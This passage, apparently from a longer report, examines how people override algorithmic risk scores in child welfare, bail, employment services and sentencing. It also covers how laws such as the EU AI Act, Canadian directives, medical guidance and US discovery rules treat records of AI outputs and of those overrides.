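Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a score much like the one in the invented hotline case. Its staff began using the tool in August 2016, and the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described it in the present tense in October 2026. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey that found 26 states had considered predictive analytics for child welfare.

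Allegheny County must investigate reports of physical or sexual abuse, according to a 2024 county summary of an evaluation by Stanford researchers. State law lets the county either investigate or dismiss other calls, which typically concern neglect or a risk of harm (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). The score helps hotline screeners decide which of these calls to investigate.

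*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version worked. Two statistical models used county records on the people connected with a call, including their past contact with child welfare, the criminal courts and mental health services. One estimated the chance that each child would be placed outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of another call about the child. The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20. The screener saw only one number, the highest score from either model for any child in the referral.

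If any child had a placement score of 18 or more, the software labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". This made investigation the default, but a screener could still close the referral with a supervisor's approval. Screeners did not need approval to investigate a family with a very low score, although that also meant disagreeing with the software.

The displayed number alone could mislead a later reader. Suppose a child in one family scores 12 for placement and 19 for another call, and a child in a second family has the reverse scores. The screener sees 19 for both families, but the default applies only to the second. A reviewer who finds "19, closed" in the first family's file might think the screener overrode the default, unless the file also includes the label or both scores.

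The outcome the score predicts has also changed. The county's 2024 report describes the score as the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, and does not mention repeat calls. The web page instead describes the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". Removal and harm are different events, because a judge may never hear about a child who is harmed at home. A reviewer reading an old score therefore needs to know what that version of the tool predicted.

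In a screening file, the screener records the allegation and the decision, the software supplies the score, and a supervisor approves any departure from the default. County policy has kept the score from the investigator who visits the family so that it does not influence the investigation. Parents do not normally see the score either, so they can dispute the investigator's findings but have little opportunity to dispute the score.

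### Overrides of wrong scores

A software fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues test whether screeners were right to depart from the score, which cannot be determined from an override log alone. For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with the agency could appear to have none. Most displayed scores were still correct or close to it, but some were far off.

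For each referral, the researchers compared the displayed score, the screener's decision, and a corrected score calculated later from the right data. They could do this only because the county had kept the displayed scores. The fault was impossible to reproduce, so a rerun of the model, like the one for the hospital's deterioration score, would have given only the corrected scores.

The study left out calls that the county had to investigate, families already under investigation and calls without a score. That left 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. The county investigated about 45 percent of them both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it didn't have the staff to investigate more, but it chose different families. The share of referrals it investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent among those with a corrected placement score of 18 or more.

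| Referrals after the tool's introduction | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Displayed as "mandatory" | 66% |
| Displayed as "mandatory", but corrected placement score below 18 | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, corrected score the same or lower | About 30% |

Screeners and supervisors closed 34 percent of referrals displayed as mandatory and 43 percent of those labeled mandatory by mistake. The 34 percent figure includes the mistaken labels, so the closure rates for correct and mistaken labels must differ by more than nine percentage points. Screeners were even better at noticing scores that were too low. They investigated referrals that should have been labeled mandatory about as often when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared.

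Outcomes after the investigations support the screeners' judgement. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency accepted for services more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest.

These results are good evidence that screeners can catch faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can tell when a properly working model is wrong. The corrected score is what the model would have produced from the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about a child. The screeners also had a good chance of noticing the fault, because they could look up the family's true history in the county's data system. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that these screeners had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and that later recruits might not do as well. The agency also made decisions about services only for the families it investigated,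 just as a bank has default figures only for the loans it made.

### Overrides and racial disparity

Screeners' decisions can also change how the tool affects different groups. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of Allegheny decisions and interviewed screeners. They estimated that if the county had followed the score alone, its investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points when screeners made the decisions. Screeners said they looked at the family's whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the score's limitations.

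The county objected that this comparison was hypothetical, since it had never let the score decide alone, and sent the researchers an updated dataset. They repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022), and the main result held. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes the screeners as having reduced bias by overriding "erroneous decisions", but a narrower gap does not by itself prove that the decisions were erroneous. Somebody would have to compare similar cases to find out which overrides were justified, as with the bank's two groups of applicants.

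*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Workers had access to a risk score for some referrals but not for others, and having the score reduced the racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children. The paper suggests that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of judging the child by a stereotype.

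The two findings are compatible because they compare screeners' decisions with different baselines. Suppose screeners without a score would investigate 50 percent of Black children and 39 percent of white children, the score alone would select 60 and 40 percent, and screeners with the score investigate 48 and 39 percent. The screeners then reduce the score's gap from 20 points to 9, and the score reduces the screeners' gap from 11 points to 9. To measure both effects, an agency needs the score for every referral, including those it closed, and a set of decisions that screeners made without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the Allegheny tool was introduced and found only a slight fall in the investigation rate for Black children and a slight rise for white children.

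Scores and decisions alone do not show why a worker disagreed. Wildeman and colleagues (2026) had an unusually full record for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, with verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing referrals in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history or on particular risk factors and did not account for context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score, but they did not object to such tools on principle.

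Stock phrases are harder to rely on in a recorded conversation than in a menu of override reasons, but caseworkers may still give a reason they found after making the decision. The study describes them as having "rationalized" their disagreements, and someone who has already decided to close a referral can easily find information that the algorithm lacks. Where caseworkers gave no thought to a middling score, their decision was a non-response, even if an analyst might class it as something else. Few people will be able to check the findings, because the county's agreement with the researchers forbids them to share the transcripts and requires them to destroy the data when the agreement ends.

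### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has used a formula to assess defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The version introduced in March 2011 was a checklist covering items such as pending cases and missed court dates. It gave each defendant between 0 and 24 points, with 0 to 5 classed as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a court officer telephoned a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, described the case and could mention the risk level, but not the points. The judge set bail within a few minutes.

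A law that took effect in June 2011 required the call between the officer and the judge to include the risk level. It also recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough. That phrase adds little, since the score was already meant to estimate whether the defendant would miss court or commit another offence. The state's court data include the risk level and the bail decision but not what the judge and the officer discussed, so a researcher can count how often judges departed from the recommendation but can't tell why.

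Because the risk levels already existed, Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The study covers about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013 and compares low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who gained a recommendation, with high-risk defendants, who did not. Release without money bail became about 50 percent more common for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Part of that increase came from judges who had previously ignored the risk level and now had to hear it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 percent of cases. After accounting for the other 20 percent, the recommendation itself increased such releases by 30 to 40 percent among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

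The recommendation affected judges' decisions even when the risk level would have given them almost no information. Among people charged with minor offences who had none of the listed risk factors, release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake less costly for the judge. In her model, a judge who sets money bail risks criticism for keeping someone in jail, and a judge who doesn't risks criticism if the person then offends or misses court. The judge sets money bail if

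P(detention) × cost of detention < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct.

Suppose money bail carries a 50 percent chance of detention, and detention is a loss of 4 to the judge, so the expected loss from money bail is 2. Release carries a 10 percent chance of misconduct, which is a loss of 30, so the expected loss from release is 3, and the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If the defendant offends, the judge can point to the recommendation, which halves the loss from misconduct to 15. The expected loss from release falls to 1.5, so the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's view of the defendant has not changed.

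The same logic makes it riskier to depart from a recommendation. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after his office sought low bail for a man who later killed people. Critics noted that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. But the Kentucky data do not measure blame directly. The law introduced the recommendation and the requirement to explain departures from it at the same time, so some judges may have followed the recommendation to avoid writing an explanation, and others because they thought the legislature was right.

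Stevenson, who first studied the reform in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that bail decisions changed sharply at first, but that judges drifted back towards their old habits and the overall release rate changed little. The Intercept (2020) puts the early rise in release without bail money at 13 percentage points. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on Kentucky and Virginia reports little or no effect on incarceration and "tremendous variation" in how closely judges followed the recommendations. These findings do not contradict Albright's, which concern the first bail decision in a case and stop in mid-2013. Release without bail money can rise without reducing the jail population, because some of the people released this way would otherwise have paid and gone home.

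Overrides also affected racial disparities differently in Kentucky than in Allegheny. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an earlier paper by Albright found that the gap between Black and white defendants grew after the reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Encouraging or discouraging overrides could therefore help a group in one agency and harm it in another.

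### Poland's profiles of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software combined them with registration data such as age and education to assign a profile. The clerk could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. Panoptykon, a Polish digital-rights foundation that obtained government documents on the system, reported that clerks had little time, worried about how their superiors would react, and often thought the software more objective than themselves.

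The job centre's database held the answers and the profile. The unemployed person could learn the profile but not how the software had calculated it, and had no formal way to appeal. Officials did not treat the profile as an administrative decision, so the usual duty to give reasons did not apply, even though the profile could rule out training or a subsidy. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme on the narrower ground that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which personal data it used. The government then abandoned the scheme.

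Such a low override rate suggests that human review did little, but it isn't conclusive, because the clerks entered the answers and could change the result without overriding it. If a man was vague about whether he would travel to another town for work, a clerk who thought he deserved more help could choose the answer that led to the better profile, and the database would show no override. An auditor could look for this only if the software kept each change to an answer along with the profile it produced.

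### Written cautions in Wisconsin

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on what must accompany a score in a sentencing file. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting but denied taking part in the shooting. Before sentencing, the state's corrections department prepared a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The scores put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation, and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

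Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company kept its method secret. The court upheld the sentence, partly because the judge had other grounds for it, but it required a written warning in any later report that contained COMPAS scores. The warning must tell judges five things:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret.
- The scores are based on data about groups, so they cannot identify a particular person as high-risk.
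- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study to validate it for Wisconsin.
- Its developers designed it to help corrections departments with matters such as treatment and supervision, not for sentencing.

This is the closest any of these agencies came to recording a system's known weaknesses in the file beside its output. However, the warning gives no error rate, so a judge learns that there are reasons to doubt the score but not how much to doubt it. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* similarly criticized the warning for not indicating how strong the objections were. The warning can also become boilerplate, like California's disclosure sentence for AI-drafted police reports. Its presence in a file shows that the judge received it, but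 not that the judge gave the score less weight.

The court also ruled that judges may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The public can normally read that explanation in the record of the hearing, but not the full corrections report, which is confidential. A judge who was influenced by the score could still truthfully cite the offence, the criminal record and the need to protect the public as reasons for the sentence.

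### What Canada requires departments to document

Canada has gone further than most governments in setting general rules for such records. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers tools that help officials decide as well as those that replace them. The 2023 text required federal departments to document "the decisions of automated decision systems" and to make the data these systems used and generated traceable. It also required a human to make the final decision where the likely impact was high or very high.

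That wording suits a system that decides alone better than one that gives advice. If software rates a benefit claim as doubtful and an officer approves it, the software has made no decision to document. A draft revision, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have covered such ratings by adding the system's "assessments" to the wording. It also contained a new duty to document clients' complaints, unexpected impacts and "human overrides", and to use them to find and correct problems.

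The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring among the changes, but does not mention overrides. If the final text follows the draft, a department should be able to calculate an override rate, because it would have both the overrides and all the assessments. It would have no record of agreement, because the draft did not require one.

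Outsiders have so far been able to check little of this. In November 2025 the government published a register of its AI systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. It found that 86 percent of the systems were for internal use, and that the entries said little about the discretion, training and handling of uncertainty that staff need to use the systems. The paper examined the register, not case files, so it does not show whether officers recorded overrides. The register's fields include each system's purpose, users, data sources, developer and results, but none is specifically for how often staff depart from the system's output.

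The government describes the register as an early version. It compiled the register from existing sources, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, and is asking the public what a later version should contain. A count of overrides would be a small addition for departments that already document them.

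## Duties to keep AI logs and to document disagreement

Canada's draft rule on human overrides is unusual because most laws on AI records concern the software's own log. A hospital can fully comply with those laws without anyone recording why a radiologist dismissed a flag. The vendor may have to build a system that can log its operation, the vendor or the hospital may have to keep that log, and the radiologist may have to record why she departed from the output.

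Suppose the AI system that flagged the head scan logs the scan's arrival, the flag, the 41 percent probability and the model version, and the hospital keeps every entry for ten years. The vendor and the hospital have done more than most laws require. But the log doesn't contain the radiologist's reason, "Calcification, unchanged since 2023 scan", unless she typed it somewhere. If she typed it into the report but the hospital has since deleted the flag, nobody can check which spot she meant.

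### What high-risk systems must log

The EU AI Act's duties to build in logging and to keep the logs apply to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as credit scoring or deciding who gets public benefits. Others are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under the laws in Annex I. Most diagnostic AI is in this second group because it counts as a medical device. Annex III does not mention child welfare, so it is unclear whether a hotline score like Allegheny's would count as high-risk.

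The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

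Overrides arguably count as relevant events under Article 12. If radiologists at one hospital began rejecting half of a system's flags, the vendor would need to know, and a log of "reject" clicks would show it. But the log would contain only the click and its time, because Article 12 does not require the vendor to ask for a reason. A radiologist who writes "no acute bleed" in a separate reporting program may never click anything in the AI system, in which case the log would miss the override.

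Article 12 specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching camera footage for a face. That log must include the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result, but it need not include what they thought of the match. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police who use such a system on recorded material to document each use in the police file, but it has no similar rule for loan files or medical charts.

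*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns the Act's requirements into a list of technical failings that software can look for in a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire. It checks that logs record the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags, and that the operator can disregard, override or reverse an output. The list does not include a missing reason for an override, so a company could pass every check without recording why an operator overrode the system.

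### Human oversight and the right to an explanation

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and decide not to follow the output in any particular situation. A lender could satisfy this with a working "override" button and staff trained to know when to use it. The article does not require staff to explain why they did or didn't override the system.

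IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends keeping more evidence of human oversight than an override button, including the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most of this describes how oversight is organised, so it would help an inspector find out whether the loan officer had the power to refuse the van loan, but not whether she had good grounds.

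The European Commission's *Article 86* is the part of the Act that comes closest to requiring a record of disagreement. People can ask for an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A lender, for example, would find it hard to explain the role of a score without knowing what the loan officer did with it.

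Still, the lender can write the explanation after the applicant asks, so it may contain a reason that someone reconstructed months later. The applicant for the van loan might not qualify, because the officer went against the score, which is much the same problem as under the GDPR. The man with the head scan has no right under Article 86, because the AI system used in his case is high-risk through Annex I. The right also applies only where other EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a federation of European consumer groups, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant would find that difficult if the lender could not say why its officer disagreed with the model.

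### When the rules apply

The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published an amending law that postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the amendments as targeted and says they left the core obligations intact. The wording of Articles 12, 14, 19, 26 and 86 is unchanged, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changes when most of them apply and to which systems.

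| System | New systems | Systems already on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's credit score | December 2, 2027 | Only after a significant design change |
| Public authority's benefits score | December 2, 2027 | By August 2, 2030 |
| Diagnostic imaging software | August 2, 2028 | Only after a significant design change, or by August 2, 2030 if intended for public authorities |

The exemption for older systems covers a type and model of system, including copies sold later. If a vendor first sells its head-scan software in June 2028, a private clinic that buys the same model in 2031 would have no duty under the Act to keep the software's logs, as long as the vendor had not significantly changed the design. Vendors update AI models often, so the reach of the exemption will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

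The amendments also allow the Commission to limit some duties for products where other EU safety law gives equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by August 2, 2027. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 12, 14 and 19, but not a hospital's duty under Article 26 to keep logs. If the Commission relaxed the logging requirement for medical devices, hospitals might still have to keep logs, but those logs could contain very little.

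It is unclear whether Article 86 already applies. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's starting date as August 2, 2026, and the amendments did not postpone it. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring and that the legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to.

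The postponement was partly because the technical standards were late. They were still unpublished in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). The standards matter because Article 12 is so general. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A provider that follows a standard officially adopted for the Act is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The international draft standard on AI logging is ISO/IEC 24970. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26, and these could settle whether a system should log overrides.

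### Six months and the time to sue

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. If the vendor's server holds the log and the hospital can see only a dashboard, the hospital may not control the log, and the duty to keep it would fall mainly on the vendor. Banks must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, which can mean a longer period.

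Suppose the man has his scan in a German hospital on March 10, 2029, and learns in January 2030 that the spot was a bleed. He would generally have until the end of 2033 to sue. German law requires the hospital to keep his chart for ten years after the treatment ends. But under the AI Act's minimum, the hospital could delete the AI log on September 10, 2029, four months before he knew he had a reason to ask for it.

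| Person | Usual time limit |
|---|---|
| German family objecting to a refused social benefit | One month, or a year if the letter did not explain how to object |
| Irish patient suing over an injury | Two years from learning of it; for a child, the two years start at 18 |
| German patient or borrower suing for damages | Three years from the end of the year in which they learned of the claim |
| French patient suing over medical treatment | Ten years from when the injury stabilised |

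The six-month minimum for keeping AI logs is long enough for an ordinary objection to a benefits decision, though perhaps not for the court case that follows. It is much too short for lawsuits such as those over birth injuries, since a person injured at birth in Ireland could sue almost 20 years later. The 25 months required for US credit files is also shorter than the time allowed for suing.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short even for the EU's own regulators. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office five years to penalise violations involving the systems it supervises, which include many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A deployer could lawfully delete the logs four and a half years before that period ends.

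A patient's lawyer could argue that six months is not "appropriate" for a medical device whose mistakes may not be discovered for years. The hospital could answer that the software's purpose is to find bleeds, not to provide evidence, and that Article 12 lists only risk control and monitoring as reasons for logging. Data protection law also gives the hospital a reason to delete the logs, since it forbids keeping identifiable data longer than necessary. As a compromise, the hospital could keep a short entry with the displayed output, the model version and the time for as long as it keeps the chart, and delete the bulky technical data earlier. Neither Article 12 nor Article 26 forbids or clearly requires this.

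### What medical regulators expect doctors to write

The duty to explain disagreement comes mostly from professional guidance. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Under this guidance, a doctor who departs from an AI recommendation should document the reasons and be ready to defend the decision if the patient does badly. A doctor who follows a recommendation should also be ready to give reasons, and following one without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

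Both doctors need a reason, but under the guidance, as with most alert software, only the one who disagrees is expected to write it down. The doctor who agreed can work out an explanation later, once the outcome is known. Recording a disagreement also puts the AI output into a chart that would otherwise omit it, as in "AI flagged possible bleed; calcification, unchanged since 2023." A doctor who accepts a flag need not mention the AI, so someone reading the charts later could get the impression that doctors consult AI mainly to disagree with it.

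State laws have so far concentrated on duties other than documenting disagreement with AI. Texas's 2025 law SB 1188 allows practitioners to use AI for recommendations on diagnosis and treatment if they review the records it creates to the Texas Medical Board's standard. They must also tell patients that they use AI, but the law does not require them to record whether they agreed with its recommendations. COPIC's advice on AI-drafted notes likewise concerns the accuracy of what doctors sign, not disagreement with a recommendation.

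The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in Britain, holds them responsible for the decisions they make with AI, under the same standards as their other work. Its *Good medical practice* (2024) says that a patient's record should usually include the relevant findings, the decisions made and the treatment proposed or provided. A radiologist could meet that standard by writing "no acute bleed, old calcification", without mentioning that the AI had flagged the scan. The UK data protection regulator's audit toolkit goes further and asks organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them.

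### Whether guidance becomes a legal standard

Guidance of this kind can influence what a court regards as reasonable, although it does not bind the court. In English law, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided that opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that judges increasingly use clinical guidelines as evidence of such a practice. A doctor who follows a guideline has strong evidence that she acted reasonably, but if she departs from it without an explanation, the court may find that she breached her duty.

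Berz argues that AI recommendations should gain similar force only if the use of the system is lawful and suitable for the patient. A body such as NICE, which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service, must also have endorsed it, and the doctor must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced its recommendation. Even then, departing from the output is not negligent in itself, but the doctor should have a clinical reason. Berz therefore wants doctors to document how they accepted, modified or set aside an output. Unlike the record in the US federation's guidance, that record covers agreement as well as disagreement.

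Under this approach, the content of a reason would matter, as well as whether the radiologist recorded one. "Calcification, unchanged since 2023" is about the patient and is easy to check. "Fourth false alarm today" would be a much weaker reason, unless the hospital could show from its own figures that only one flag in four was right. The radiologist would then be relying on a known limitation of the tool, which Berz accepts as a possible justification.

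A person can have a reason for overriding an AI recommendation and fail to record it. Suppose two radiologists dismiss the same AI flag after comparing the scan with the patient's 2023 scan, but only one records the comparison. If the spot turns out to be a bleed that no competent radiologist would have recognised, neither was negligent in dismissing it, and the missing note did not injure the patient. However, the radiologist who wrote nothing will have a harder time proving what she did, and a court may sometimes draw an inference against a party that failed to keep information.

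Medical boards can discipline a doctor for inadequate records alone, even if no patient was injured. A duty to document disagreement may therefore become binding through discipline before any court treats it as part of the standard of care. As a precedent, the same federation published model guidelines in 1998 on prescribing controlled drugs for pain. The guidelines included keeping accurate and complete records, and many state boards adopted them in whole or in part.

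However, a duty to explain every override would be hard to enforce. If a court or board treated each missing reason as a fault, it would find fault with nearly every doctor on the Riyadh wards, including the many whose overrides were right. The duty is more realistic for the cases Berz has in mind, in which a validated system makes a high-confidence recommendation within its intended use. To apply such a rule, a hospital would have to record the system's confidence along with its output.

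## Whether AI outputs and override logs can be obtained in a lawsuit

A hospital will often have to hand over an AI log that still exists when a patient sues, even if no law required the hospital to keep it. Information is discoverable if one side can demand it during discovery. The test for admissibility, whether a judge will let the jury see or hear the information, is harder to meet. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), from a dispute over an insurer's algorithm, quotes the federal rule that information "need not be admissible in evidence to be discoverable".

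The man with the head scan might therefore obtain the flag and still be unable to present it to a jury. He would have to show that the log entry is genuine, and the hospital could object that a flag from a system that is usually wrong would mislead jurors more than help them.

Discovery can reach material outside the chart, however a hospital has defined its legal medical record. *Diagnosing and Treating Legal Ailments of the Electronic Health Record* (Artigliere, Brouillard and colleagues, 2017) criticises the health industry for relying too much on definitions it writes for itself. It also warns that users can change some settings in record systems at will, including ones that affect the integrity of the record. Patients have a right to a copy of their chart without a lawsuit, but that right covers less than discovery, and in Washington State it did not get Gail Raphael the recording of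 her appointment.

### The federal tests applied to the flag

Most US malpractice suits are in state courts, but many states have discovery rules similar to the federal ones. Under the federal rules, a party can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges assess proportionality by considering the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the material would help to resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the benefit. The party who wants the material must show that it is relevant, and a party who objects to the burden must show that it is excessive.

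The flag should be easy to obtain, because it bears on whether the radiologist had a warning and what she did about it, and exporting one entry for one scan should be quick. A demand for every flag she dismissed in five years would be harder to justify, because it involves many other patients and one careless dismissal does not prove another. A judge might order the hospital to produce only the totals. The hospital may want to use those totals itself, since they would show that only about one flag in four is right.

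A party must produce what is in its possession, custody or control. If the vendor's server holds the log and the hospital sees only a dashboard, the dispute will be over whether the hospital controls the log. Some federal courts ask whether the hospital has a legal right to the log, which its contract may provide. Others also count a practical ability to get it. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole of Audit Trails* (Jacob, 2024), a guide for patients' lawyers, cites rulings from New York, Florida and Connecticut that interpret control broadly. It advises lawyers to request the contract and subpoena the vendor immediately. A vendor outside the lawsuit usually has no duty to preserve data until it receives a subpoena, and its software may delete the log before then.

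The hospital's duty to preserve the log begins when it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A letter from the man's lawyer would trigger the duty, and it might also begin if the hospital discovered that the spot was a bleed and that the delay had seriously injured him. From then on, the hospital must suspend routine deletion of the relevant data, including data it controls on the vendor's server. It does not have to keep every patient's AI log in case one of them sues.

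Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits what a judge can do about lost electronic data, such as log entries that a vendor's software deletes after 90 days. It applies if a party should have preserved the data, did not take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it.

| What happened to the flag | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The software deleted it before anyone expected a claim | No sanction |
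| The software deleted it after the lawyer's letter, but the vendor has a backup | No sanction under this rule once the hospital produces the backup |
| The software deleted it after the letter because nobody told the vendor to stop | If the loss harms the man's case, steps to repair the harm, such as letting him present evidence about the deletion |
| Staff deleted it to keep it from him | The judge may tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable to the hospital, or even decide the case for him |

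Rerunning the software might replace part of a lost entry. The stored scan doesn't change, so the same version of the software should normally flag the same spot again. But a rerun would not show whether the outline was on the radiologist's screen or which button she clicked. State courts can also be stricter than federal courts about lost evidence. New York, for example, allows an adverse inference (a conclusion that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it) even if the loss was only negligent.

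### Rulings on audit trails

No reported malpractice judgment yet appears to have depended on a log of a clinician overriding an AI system. The closest precedents concern audit trails, which US courts have repeatedly ordered hospitals to produce. Tewfik and colleagues describe several of these disputes.

In *Vargas v. Lee*, a patient developed gangrene after foot surgery in 2012 and needed an amputation. His lawyers requested the audit trail to check whether the chart was complete and unaltered. The court ordered the hospital to produce it, noting that the request covered only the period immediately after the operation. The patient won the case, but it is unclear how much the audit trail contributed.

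In *Miller v. Sauberman*, a patient's chart contained conflicting entries on the same day about whether the patient had pressure ulcers, and the patient wanted to know who had first noted them and when. The defendant estimated that producing the data would cost $250,000, but the judge ordered it anyway. The hospital's outdated and poorly supported record system hurt the defence's position.

*Gilbert v. Highland Hospital* is closer to the head-scan case. The court allowed the patient's side access to the audit trail to find out whether the senior emergency doctor had reviewed the records before the patient went home. A lawyer could make a similar argument for a log that shows whether a radiologist opened a marked image. In *Baker v. Geisinger Community Medical Center*, the audit trail request covered access by anyone for any purpose, including after the patient's discharge. According to Jacob,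 the court found the audit trail relevant and obtainable without significant cost or hardship.

Jacob also argues that HIPAA entitles patients to audit trails without a lawsuit. His argument relies on an industry standard, cited in federal regulations, that calls audit trails an indispensable part of the medical record. But those regulations set requirements for certified software, and different rules govern patients' access. State law may be more useful. Jacob cites a Montana case in which a federal court held that state law required disclosure of audit trails, and a Wyoming ruling that they are "health care information" under that state's statute.

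A log may also need explanation. Jacob recommends questioning a hospital representative under oath about what the log's codes mean, and visiting the hospital to see the record as staff see it. A visit could show how prominent an AI flag is on the screen, if the display has not changed since the patient's scan.

### Computer marks on mammograms

Radiologists faced a similar problem after the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms in 1998. The system marked spots that might be cancer, and the radiologist was supposed to read the images first and then check the marks. Federal rules required clinics to keep the mammograms for at least five years, but many did not keep the marks. Radiologists and lawyers debated whether to save them and whether a dismissed mark was fair evidence of negligence, but little case law resulted.

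A patient whose cancer the software had marked could argue that the cancer was visible and that the radiologist knew where to look. The radiologist could answer that the software marked far too much. Suppose that among 1,000 women screened, 5 have cancer, and the software marks 4 of those cancers but also makes an average of two false marks per examination, roughly the rate of early systems. Only 4 of its 2,004 marks, or about 1 in 500, are on a cancer. A radiologist who dismisses a mark is therefore nearly always right, but lawsuits come from the rare exceptions.

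A mark from such a system is therefore much weaker evidence than the head-scan flag, which is right about one time in four.

Deleting the marks did not fully protect radiologists, because an expert witness could run detection software on the stored mammogram. But if the expert used a newer version, a mark would show only that the newer software could find the cancer, not that the radiologist had received a warning.

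### Discovery in the nH Predict case

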